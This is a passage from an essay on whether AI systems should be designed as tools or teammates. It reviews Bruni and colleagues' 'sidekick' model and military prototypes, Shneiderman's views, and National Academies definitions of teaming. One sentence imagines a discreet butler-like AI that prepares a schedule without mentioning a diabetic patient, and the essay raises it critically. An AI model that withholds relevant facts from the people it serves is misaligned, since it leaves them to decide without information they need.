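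In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) propose a "sidekick" that includes what the heuristics leave out. It is modeled on fictional characters such as Batman's butler, Alfred, who does some of the work and makes the rest easier. A good butler, they write, learns his employer's preferences, anticipates the employer's needs and stays discreet. The user can turn off the sidekick's help.

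ALFRED, CHEWBACCA and MAVERICK are prototypes for military work. ALFRED searches hundreds of thousands of documents for Army intelligence analysts. It works in the background without interrupting them and learns from everything they do. CHEWBACCA gives junior Navy mechanics step-by-step instructions through augmented-reality glasses. MAVERICK helps missile defence analysts find patterns in the output of simulations.

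Bruni and colleagues say the metaphor led to design ideas that earlier approaches couldn't have produced. That seems unlikely, since the agents that Maes defended in 1997 also used information about a person's interests to help without being asked. They report no measurements of whether the prototypes improved anyone's work, and "Sidekick" is a trademark of Aptima, the company where two of the three work. None of their six design principles is that a sidekick should object to an instruction. A discreet butler might have prepared a new theatre schedule before the manager asked for one, without mentioning the diabetic patient.

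Shneiderman has loosened his position a little. In his book, he approves of designs that build proven features from teammate models into devices under human control. His advice is aimed at designers, and he says users should feel free to call their computers teammates.

He still describes any computer as "just a tool (or a supertool)". Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, objected to this in their 2026 correspondence. Shah agreed that AI is a tool, but pointed out that a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know or make it unclear who deserves credit for the result. He thought "supertool" expressed this difference well and wished he had used the word himself. His objection is close to Rayo's warning about the word "tool". The scale of assertiveness supports them both, because it puts any machine that filters information or draws inferences at level 4 or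 above. By that standard, a control panel with defaults set by AI already influences its user.

### Giving up the word

The defenders could stop using the word "team" and keep most of their engineering. The interdependence analysis table and the argument about rising autonomy work just as well without the word.

Dropping the term might even make the requirements clearer, because researchers use "teaming" for different things. The National Academies committee describes NASA work in which teaming requires two-way communication about a mission's goals, transparency about what the automation is doing, and interfaces that let the operator direct how tasks are divided. Shneiderman could accept most of this. The committee also cites the AI researcher Kenneth Forbus, who thinks an AI system needs autonomy that includes "needs and drives" of its own. A hospital that ordered a scheduling "teammate"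 would not know which of these it was getting.

It makes sense, then, that the committee listed Klein, Feltovich and Woods with Shneiderman. They agreed with him about how far machines fall short of human partners, but disagreed about what to ask of machines anyway, such as whether machines should notice a person's difficulties and help revise a plan.

Those are the requirements most at risk if designers drop the word, since a designer who pictures a tool may never consider whether it should detect that its user is overloaded. But the word doesn't seem to protect them very well. Rayo's group kept "team player" and wrote heuristics that mostly leave out the machine's side of the relationship, while Bruni and colleagues dropped "teammate" and built software meant to anticipate its user's needs. Two groups are too few to settle the matter, but their work suggests that defenders of the word who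 want machines to understand people should ask for that directly and show, feature by feature, that it helps.
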